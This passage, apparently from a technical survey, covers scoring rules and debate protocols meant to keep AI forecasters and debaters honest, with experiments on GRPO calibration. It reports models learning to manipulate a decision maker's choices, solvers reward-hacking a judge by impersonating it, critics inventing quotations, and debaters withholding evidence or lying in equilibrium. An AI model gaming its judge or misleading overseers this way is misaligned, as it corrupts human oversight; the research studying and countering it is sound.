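Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers must build them in deliberately. This follows for symmetric scores, but a developer willing to reward good outcomes directly has other options.

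### Testing the idea in a toy environment

Hudson tested the scheme with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and chose actions at random, favoring those with higher expected utility.

Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and let the training gradient pass through the forecast's effect on the decision, which gave the models the incentive to manipulate. One group had no protection against this incentive. In a second group, each model competed with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In a third, the two competing forecasts came from one model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, so the forecasts differed slightly.

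The unprotected models became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. But their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under both competitive schemes, accuracy and utility kept rising, and the differences from the unprotected models were statistically significant. Manipulation reinforced itself in the unprotected group. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the decision maker away from that action, and the less often it had to correct the forecast.

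In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the gradient through the decision. This is expected from the algebra, because identical forecasts earn zero under every action, so changing the decision does not change the reward. The version with slightly different forecasts removed manipulation faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility than removing the gradient. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two competitive versions was not.

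The results held up when Hudson used the average rule, the Brier score or more than two models. They show that the incentives work in training when the manipulation comes from a known gradient. Hudson expects that in practice manipulation would more likely come from a model that searches for high-scoring forecasts, or from developers repeatedly selecting the models that look most accurate, but the experiments don't test either of these.

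### When one model knows more

The theorem assumes that all the models have access to the true chances. To see what can go wrong without this, suppose action 1 succeeds 60% of the time and two models both have this figure. Action 2 succeeds 40% of the time if a certain trial went well, which happens one time in four, and never succeeds otherwise. Only model A has the trial's result, so model B's truthful forecast for action 2 is a 10% chance of success.

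If the trial went well and A is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and both models have an expected reward of zero. But if A reports 61% for action 2, the decision maker takes that action instead, and the chance of success falls from 60% to 40%. A's forecast is then off by 21 points and B's by 30, so under the Brier score A's expected reward is 0.3² − 0.21² = 0.046. Since A gains by misreporting, it is not an equilibrium for both models to be honest.

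B can protect itself by reporting something other than its own belief. If B expects A to promote action 2 only when the trial went well, B should report 40%, the chance that action 2 succeeds in the cases where the decision maker would take it. A then has nothing to gain, and the decision maker takes action 1. The decision is right, but B's forecast for action 2 is four times its actual belief.

If B knows nothing and always reports 50%, its Brier score is 0.75 whatever happens. A's reward is then its own Brier score minus 0.75, so A again prefers predictable actions. The forecasts in Hudson's experiments differed slightly without causing dishonesty, but those differences came from random variation within one model. This is a much milder case than one model having evidence that the other lacks. Hudson lists this assumption among the open problems.

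*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) has a result about a related contest that is not encouraging. In the contest, a decision maker and an adviser, such as a government and an opposition, each name an action in every period, and one of them has all the other's information and more. An observer sees only the result of the decision maker's action. Each player wants only to be judged the better informed, so the contest is zero-sum.

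If both contestants choose their actions at the same time, the observer can identify the better-informed side in the long run by averaging a suitable score. If one responds to the other's choice, no such score works in general. Even with simultaneous choices between two actions, a score that identifies the better-informed side cannot guarantee more than half the welfare of the best decisions, and choosing at random would achieve half. A contest can therefore reveal who knows more and still lead to bad decisions. This result doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem, because these contestants choose actions and don't report probabilities.

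### Rejected actions and shared lies

Even when models have equal knowledge, they can still make false forecasts in equilibrium about the actions that the decision maker rejects. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a model can report anything from 0% to 50% for action 2 without giving an honest rival a way to gain under the Brier score. The rival could exploit the false forecast only by getting the decision maker to take action 2. To do that, it would have to report more than 50%, which would make its own forecast wrong by at least 25 points.

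The safe range is narrower when the second choice is nearly as good as the first. If action 2 actually succeeded 45% of the time, a model could safely report only 40% to 50%. Using the logarithmic score also narrows the range, from 0–50% to about 8–50% with the original 25% chance, because that score penalizes forecasts near zero more heavily.

Competition also doesn't stop models from lying together. Two models that both report 20% for action 1 each receive zero, as they would if both were honest. If they have some other incentive to steer the decision maker toward action 2, they can give the false forecast without lowering their reward, as long as neither deviates. In training, two copies that always give identical answers would never receive the 0.09 reward for deviating, so some variation between their forecasts is useful.

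### Randomizing, or paying for good outcomes

A single forecaster can be enough if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If action 2 has a 1% chance, the forecaster receives 100 times its score when the decision maker takes that action. Each action's score then counts equally on average, however rarely the action is taken, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the actions' probabilities.

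The decision maker must actually be willing to take the terrible actions, though, and must know the exact probability of each action. Very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data. Hudson shows that with competing models, the decision maker can limit its randomizing to actions it would consider acceptable if it knew the truth. Under some conditions on how it randomizes, the forecasts in every equilibrium are then honest for all actions that have a positive chance of being chosen. One condition is that making one action look worse never rules out another.

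Another approach rewards the model for the decision maker's success. Suppose the organizer adds one point to the Brier score whenever the outcome is good. An honest forecast of q then has an expected score of

1 − q(1 − q) + q = 1 + q²,

which rises with the chance of a good outcome. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honesty earns 1.25 and talking down action 1 earns 1.06. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the score is no longer symmetric.

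Oesterheld and Conitzer published this approach in 2020. With more complicated preferences, rewarding the model in proportion to the decision maker's utility makes it recommend the best action but gives it no strict incentive to report the probabilities accurately. Boeken and colleagues add a strictly proper score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the utility difference between two actions. The organizer must know a lower bound on that difference.

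Hudson's main objection is that the organizer has to specify the decision maker's utility, which is difficult for complicated outcomes. If the organizer instead asks the decision maker afterwards, an outcome that changes their preferences or prevents an honest answer could earn the model a high reward. A symmetric relative score avoids both problems because the organizer only needs to know what happened.

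Boeken and colleagues also propose estimating the difficulty of each forecast from repeated cases. If a model reports f for n similar cases under one action, and the event happens in a fraction r of them, they charge it

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared error of the forecast, so a more predictable action brings no advantage. The method needs only one forecaster but at least two comparable cases for each action. Hudson's scheme uses an honest rival's score to measure difficulty instead, so a single case is enough.

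*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states that an ordinary proper score remains safe for an adviser if the adviser's report does not change the probabilities of the outcome used to score it. An organizer can ensure this by scoring the report against a measurement made beforehand, or by making the decision before reading the report.

### Letting the models choose which outcomes matter

All these schemes start with a fixed list of outcomes, but a decision maker may not know which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the competition to choosing which outcomes to predict. In its example, a company decides whether to keep its old software or install an update. The possible outcomes are exceeding the target (worth 10), meeting it (9), a minor failure (5) and a major failure (0).

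With all four probabilities, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the update 7.45. Grouping the two successes doesn't change the decision. But if the models also group the two failures, and the company assumes the outcomes within each group are equally likely, the values become 7.4 and 7.75. The company then installs the update, because the grouping hides the update's much higher risk of a major failure.

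Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward can make a single model always choose the simplest adequate grouping of outcomes. Sometimes that grouping puts every outcome together, so such a reward would have to be highest for a report that does this. A model could then earn the highest reward by giving the same report even when that report hides something important.

Their solution is a zero-sum contest in which the first model proposes a grouping and the second may divide it further. The first gets more reward for a simpler grouping, but loses a large amount to the second if the finer version changes the decision. In equilibrium, the first model proposes the simplest grouping for which no further division would change the decision, and the second repeats it. Combining this contest with Hudson's relative score can also produce probabilities, but the proof still assumes that both models have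 the same beliefs.

Their experiments tested how well models choose information, not whether competing models report their probabilities honestly. In one, a model learned which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a judge. After 400 training steps, it revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge still identified more than 98.5% of the digits correctly.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 choose between two pieces of code that Sonnet couldn't see. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strong demands for brevity reduced this to just under two but made the tests less useful. When prompts described the contest and asked Opus to maximize its score, Sonnet chose more accurately, and with fewer tests, than it did under the ordinary prompts. When Hudson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on the contest's rewards, six learned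 to propose fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight.

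## Debate, where a judge replaces the outcome

All the schemes so far depend on an outcome, but for some questions, such as whether a long proof is sound or which of two plans is safer, no outcome may arrive in time to be useful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue such a question in front of a human judge. Each model states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

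In debate, the judge's verdict replaces the outcome, and the debaters' arguments affect that verdict. Forecasts can influence events too, but the organizer of a forecasting contest eventually sees what happened, while the organizer of a debate may never find out whether the judge was right.

### Scoring a probability against the verdict

A win-or-lose reward reveals little about a debater's beliefs. A debater that can defend either of two answers will defend the one it expects to win, whether it puts the chance of winning at 51% or 99%. Its choice shows at most which answer it expects the judge to prefer. Even if it is 70% sure that one answer is right, it will defend the other if it expects that one to win.

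The organizer can also ask each debater for the probability that a particular answer is correct. It can then reward each with its own Brier score minus its rival's, using the verdict as the outcome. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A debater that believes the answer with probability 0.9 expects the judge to accept it with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

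so its best report is 0.74. Even a debater that is certain should report only 0.8. These are honest forecasts of the judge's verdict, but the organizer wanted to know about the answer.

An organizer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let e₁ be the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer, and e₀ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The "surrogate" score that Chen and colleagues use in their randomized mechanisms gives a report p

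[(1 − e₀)s(p, 1) − e₁s(p, 0)]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the judge accepts the answer, and

[(1 − e₁)s(p, 0) − e₀s(p, 1)]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the judge rejects it.

With both error rates at 20%, a report of 0.9 scores 1.257 if the judge accepts the answer and −0.077 if it doesn't. If the answer is correct, the average is 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99, which is the Brier score the report would earn against the truth. The average also matches the Brier score if the answer is wrong, so a debater whose belief is 0.9 does best to report it, even if it doesn't know how often the judge errs. The weighted-score formula produces rewards that sum to zero for any scores, including these.

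The correction makes the rewards noisier, because its denominator shrinks as the judge's error rates rise. With 20% error rates, scores range from −0.33 to 1.33, and with 40% error rates they range from −2 to 3. At 40%, a debater that stakes 1 against an equal rival could lose 2.5 under the weighted-score mechanism.

A more serious problem is that the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same whatever the debaters do. Suppose a debater thinks an answer is 50% likely to be correct, but has an argument that would make the judge accept the answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. If the organizer still corrects for 20% error rates, the debater's best strategy is to use the argument and report 100%. Its expected score is 1.17, compared with 0.75 for an honest report after a fair debate. Subtracting the rival's score cancels this gain if the rival anticipates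 the argument and also reports 100%, but then neither report is informative about whether the answer is correct.

Training can produce this kind of change. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model learned to solve mathematics problems with no opponent and a weaker model's verdict as its main reward. The judge never changed, but its verdicts became steadily less accurate as the solver learned to exploit its weaknesses, so error rates measured at the start would soon have been wrong. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

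### Misleading the rival and withholding evidence

Normality gives a model an incentive to mislead its rival or withhold evidence from it, and even a perfect judge would not remove that incentive. Truthfulness applies only to the report that the organizer scores, not to what a model tells its rival beforehand.

Suppose debater A has a document that makes an answer 90% likely, and debater B, who hasn't seen it, thinks the answer is 50% likely. Each receives its own Brier score minus the other's. If A keeps the document to itself, it expects to gain (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. If A shares it and B moves to 90%, A expects to gain nothing. If A persuades B that the answer is only 20% likely, A expects to gain 0.49. In all three cases, A does best by honestly reporting 90% to the organizer.

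When a judge decides the winner, the debaters have a similar incentive to mislead it. A debater has no reason to mention evidence against its own answer, and if its rival doesn't have that evidence, the judge never hears it. Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver against a critic whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. When the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and it learned to nitpick ambiguities in the wording of the problems. A prompt that told it to attack every solution led to the same behaviour.

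An organizer who has the correct answers could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of solutions, and the critic learned slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so persuading this judge of the truth seems to have been harder. An organizer with the correct answers also doesn't need a debate to train the solver.

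### The case for paying opponents

Rivalry also gives each debater a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two models debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If each model always makes its best reply, the judge can decide the question from the single line of argument they follow, without hearing every argument about both places.

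"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% after a debate. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could win with any wrong digit, accuracy after a debate was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

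The debaters in this experiment could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues point out that debate cannot settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody can ever show the coin. They also worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, in which case a true rebuttal would not help.

Competition alone doesn't guarantee honesty, even if every debater knows the right answer. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Debaters take turns choosing one of two answers, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue for the answer they chose. The judge counts every argument as new evidence, so the answer with more advocates wins. The true answer is slightly easier to argue for, so it wins ties. One randomly chosen debater on the winning side receives the reward. The debaters also very slightly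 prefer that the judge be wrong.

With two debaters, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take the whole reward. With three, they all lie. If the first told the truth, the second could lie, and the third, who can make either side win, would side with the lie. The two liars would then split the reward between themselves instead of among all three. Sornwanee proves that debaters tell the truth whenever their number is even and lie whenever it is odd. This pattern reverses if lies are slightly easier to argue for and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. The result depends on the judge giving repeated arguments full weight, but it shows that adding a debater can turn an honest equilibrium into a dishonest one.

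### When the honest side can afford to win

An honest debater must also be able to find the other side's error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give conditions under which it can. In outline, one model writes out its reasoning step by step, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and a human checks that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins with probability above one half, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps of work to debate a problem that takes T steps to solve. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

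This also limits how much debaters can raise the judge's error rate. As long as one side is honest and competent, nothing the other side says can push the chance of a wrong verdict above a fixed level below one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict lowers that chance further. For this to work, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a human can judge reliably.

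Writing out everything is impractical for very long arguments. A model could instead break its claim into a few subclaims, let its opponent pick one to challenge, and repeat the process. But this lets a dishonest model hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a model claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The model divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. Finding the false claim would require factoring the number, which is infeasible, so the honest model can only guess which one to challenge.

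### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this by letting the honest side express its uncertainty. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. This repeats until a human judges one small claim directly.

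In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while holding that exactly one is false. If the prover doesn't know which one is false either, it can't pick a claim for which 90% is reliably wrong, so it gains nothing on average by challenging the estimator's probabilities.

The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0. The prover's total reward is

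V = [1 if z = a, otherwise 0]/ρ^(d+1) + Σ cₖ(vₖ − pₖ)/ρᵏ + c₀(h − p₀), summing over k from d to 1,

and the estimator's reward is −V. The two add up to exactly zero in every debate. (The published protocol leaves the first term out of its final sum, but the proofs include it.) The symbols are:

- a is the prover's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- z is a random draw that is 1 with the estimator's initial probability of yes.
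- pₖ is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion in round k.
- cₖ is +1 if the prover says that pₖ is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.
- vₖ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim follows from a random draw of answers to its subclaims, using the estimator's new probabilities.
- h is the human's final judgement, 1 or 0.
- ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims.

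Each term after the first works like a trade. The estimator must quote a price, pₖ, for a contract that pays vₖ, and the prover may buy one, sell one or decline. Each trade is ρ times as large as the one before, so an estimator that lies early eventually loses more than it gained.

Suppose ρ is 4, d is 1, and the prover correctly answers yes. An honest estimator gives this a probability of 1 and loses 1/16. If it says 50% instead, it saves 1/32 on average in the first term. If it then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict its 50% and let the prover gain 1/8. If it keeps its probabilities consistent with the 50%, at least one subclaim's probability must be off by at least 1/8. The prover picks that subclaim, and the human's judgement again gives the prover 1/8. Either way, the estimator loses at least 5/32 in total, compared with 2/32 if it is honest.

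These rewards are not truthful for the estimator in the sense of the earlier sections. Suppose that in a single trade the estimator believes 90% and knows that the prover believes 70%. If the estimator quotes 71%, the prover sells, and the estimator expects to gain 0.19. If it quotes its true belief of 90%, it expects to gain nothing. The estimator therefore does best by quoting probabilities that the prover can't exploit, whatever the estimator believes. The protocol aims only to make the prover's answer correct.

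Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it does so under three conditions:

- Provability: the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument.
- Stability: if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρε.
- A prover-led equilibrium: the prover settles on a strategy first, and the estimator then finds its best response. In training, this means updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

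The estimator also needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, by a factor that rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision fixes with a new definition of stability.

The conditions rule out some good arguments. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong together to overturn it. A proof with a hundred steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. If the prover has no stable argument, it can't earn the full reward even when it is right. The protocol is then useless for that question but still safe, because a false argument can't earn the full reward either.

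The guarantee also requires provability and stability to hold for nearly all questions. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, ensuring that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires that each condition fail on no more than about two questions in a million. The prover's reward for an honest answer would be about 0.0002, on a scale where the last trade can be worth 1. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and training might need much less. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, which is about a thousand here.

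### Training models to debate

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a single model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both solver and critic on problems like those in a high-school mathematics olympiad. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If a fraction r of its votes favoured the solver, the solver received r and the critic 1 − r, apart from penalties for length and formatting. Because r and 1 − r add up to 1, they create the same incentives as a zero-sum game.

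Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic made more difference later in training, when accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic but fell without it as the solver learned to exploit the judge. This matters because an organizer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

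The result depended on limiting what the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the organizer restricts them.

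All of these problems had checkable answers. For harder questions, the main evidence is judges' accuracy after reading debates between models not trained to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser who argued for one statement, right or wrong, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

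This is a real improvement, but the verdict would still be a poor outcome to score against. If these judges erred equally often in both directions, a debater certain of its answer should report only 58%, and the surrogate correction would make the range of scores more than six times as wide. When the judges were weaker AI models, the effect of debate varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

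Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposed solution, and both sides could win, so the contest was not zero-sum. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an organizer can test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

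### What debaters' confidence is worth

Overconfidence is easy to detect in a zero-sum debate because the two models' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If each model estimates its own chance at 75% on average over many debates, the two estimates are too high by a total of 50 points.

A relative score won't reduce this overconfidence if both models share it equally, because their losses cancel, as they do when identical copies make the same mistake.

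A debater's role may also affect how well its confidence indicates whether its argument is sound. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent, the proposer, argue for an essay's grade and another, the critic, challenge that argument. They measured confidence by the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words, and used a separate model to flag serious reasoning failures. Confidence separated flawed arguments from sound ones with a reliability of 0.804 for the proposer and 0.634 for the critic, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is preliminary and comes from one kind of task, but it is a reason to give a critic's confidence less weight than a proposer's.

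### Cooperative debate

In much of the research on "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the group's final answer comes from a vote or from the most confident model. There is usually no judge to persuade and no reward for beating the others, so a model doesn't gain from another's mistake. Evidence that this method works is therefore only weak evidence that zero-sum debate does.

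Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Lin and Hooi used separate questions to adjust these numbers to match how often the model was right, and showed the adjusted numbers to both models. The more confident model's answer became the pair's answer. The last column below shows a different system, in which one model always had to oppose the other.

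| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with adjusted confidence | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM (arithmetic), with Llama | 62.8 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 59.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), with Llama | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), with Llama | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| MATH (mathematics), with Llama | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
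| BIGGSM, with Phi-4 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with Phi-4 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 78.1 | 66.9 |
| MMLU, with Phi-4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 76.6 |
| MATH, with Phi-4 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 74.4 |

Adding confidence improved on plain debate in all eight rows, and the group beat its better member in seven. Forced opposition did worse than plain debate in seven rows. Lin and Hooi observed that the opposing model gave wrong answers even to questions it could have answered correctly. Irving and colleagues' version of zero-sum debate allows both models to give the same answer, so this finding counts against assigning sides more than against competition.

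Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* why plain debate often fails to beat a simple vote. If identical models give equal weight to every answer they read, their average probability of settling on the correct one stays the same from round to round. Weighting answers by confidence can raise that probability if confident answers are right more often. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence honestly, rewarding them with a logarithmic score against the correct answer plus a bonus for being right.

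The bonus is necessary because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69 if it gives that answer, but it could score close to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. At 50% confidence, a bonus of 1.39 times the weight on the score just offsets this advantage. At 10%, the bonus must be about 3.25 times the weight, and the required bonus keeps growing as the model becomes less sure. Under the Brier score, a bonus equal to the weight is enough at every level of confidence.

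The group also needs a confidence for its final answer. If two models agree and each is 80% sure, treating them as independent means multiplying their odds, which gives 94%. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that this rule makes the group overconfident, because models that have read each other's arguments partly repeat the same evidence. In their tests with 30 pairs of models on five benchmarks, shrinking the combined log-odds by a constant factor made the group's confidence more accurate without changing its answers. For example, a factor of one half would bring the 94% back to 80%, the confidence of each model alone.

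## Training and weighting groups of models

A developer can use rewards to train models as well as to rank or pay them. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. If the models are separate and can't affect the outcome or each other, making their rewards zero-sum barely changes what they learn.

### Subtracting a rival's score

Suppose a model gives answer y with probability π(y) and then receives a reward R. Policy-gradient methods, which most developers use to train language models by reinforcement, estimate how the expected reward changes with the model's parameters by averaging

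R · ∇ log π(y)

over sampled answers, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Now subtract from R a baseline b that is independent of the model's own answer. The average changes by

E[b · ∇ log π(y)] = E[b] · Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = E[b] · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities of all the answers always sum to 1.

A rival's score is a baseline of this kind, so subtracting it from the model's own score doesn't change the model's expected gradient. The weighted-score mechanism also multiplies the gradient by mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M), which works like a change in the learning rate.

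A model's own score and the zero-sum reward, which subtracts the rival's score, differ in how noisy they are. Under the Brier score, a model that reports 80% scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, a gap of 0.6. If its rival reports 75%, the zero-sum reward is +0.0225 or −0.0775, a gap of 0.1. If the rival reports 20%, the gap is 1.2. In general, if the model reports p₁ and the rival p₂, the gap is 2|p₁ − 0.5| for the model's own score and 2|p₁ − p₂| for the zero-sum reward. Subtracting the rival's score therefore reduces the noise only if the rival's report is closer to the model's than 50% is.

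### When a zero sum does change what models learn

The derivation fails if the model's answer affects the baseline. A zero-sum reward then gives the model a reason to mislead its rival or withhold evidence from it, as in debate. An individual score does not create this incentive. If forecasts influence the outcome, the rival's score also cancels any advantage a model would gain by making events more predictable, as in Hudson's scheme.

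Shared parameters cause a different problem. If one model produces two competing forecasts and the developer adds their rewards before differentiating, the sum is always zero, so its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer has to train each forecast on its own reward alone and treat the other forecast as fixed. Hudson did this in one experiment by freezing the competing copy.

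Some developers train several models and keep the one with the highest total reward. If all the models answer the same questions with equal stakes, their zero-sum rewards put them in the same order as their own scores. If they answer different questions, zero-sum rewards partly correct for differences in difficulty. In both cases, this selection can favor models that exaggerate, as a single prize does.

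### Samples that compete with each other

Many developers already train language models with zero-sum rewards, though they rarely call them that. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question from one model and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If the answers are forecasts and the reward is a proper score, this subtraction gives the weighted-score mechanism with equal stakes, with the model's samples as the competing forecasters. A related method, RLOO, instead subtracts the average of the other samples' rewards, which gives exactly Kilgour and Gerchak's rule.

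GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. With G samples, this multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G and leaves its direction unchanged. If all the samples face the same rival forecast, competing with another model doesn't affect the gradient, because the rival's score lowers every sample's reward by the same amount and the subtraction removes it.

Standard GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts every group on the same scale. The results still sum to zero, but honesty is no longer optimal.

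With two samples, the division gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model reports 70% in one sample and 90% in the other. The higher report gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, although its expected Brier score is worse by 0.04. Without the division, it would average −0.02. The same reasoning applies to any two reports, so whenever an event is more likely than not, training pushes the model towards 100%.

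In larger groups, the effect depends on how widely the scores vary in each outcome. Let q be the event's true chance, and suppose the samples cluster around a report p. By the general formula for proper scores, a small change in the report changes the score by (x − p)G″(p) times that amount. The scores' standard deviation is therefore proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it does not. Dividing by it gives the two outcomes new weights, and the gradient pushes the model towards

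qp/[qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

instead of q. In other words, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If the true chance is 70% and the samples cluster around 50%, the target is 70%. Once they cluster around 70%, the target becomes 84.5%, and once they reach 84.5%, it becomes 92.7%. The factor G″ cancels, so every smooth strictly proper score has this problem.

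Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this effect in training. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The model learned one forecast per category under the logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, it came to forecast 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a rate below 50%. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell.

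| Training method | Calibration error, synthetic questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO, which learns its baseline | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that the division causes overconfidence under strictly proper scores in general. The calculation above supports this, at least for large groups whose reports cluster tightly.

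*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers, where the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one answer to another. In its tests on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the division made forecasts too extreme. It worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever one the model was trained on, and did not significantly change accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as several teams that train forecasting models now do. A developer who wants to rescale rewards can safely divide by a number fixed before the outcome is known, because this scales the rewards equally whichever outcome occurs.

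### Reinvesting rewards as the next round's stakes

Rewards can also change how much an organizer relies on each model. The organizer can give each model a weight, with the weights summing to 1. In each round, it either follows one model, drawn with probability equal to its weight, or uses the weighted average forecast. Once the outcome is known, it gives more weight to the models that did well.

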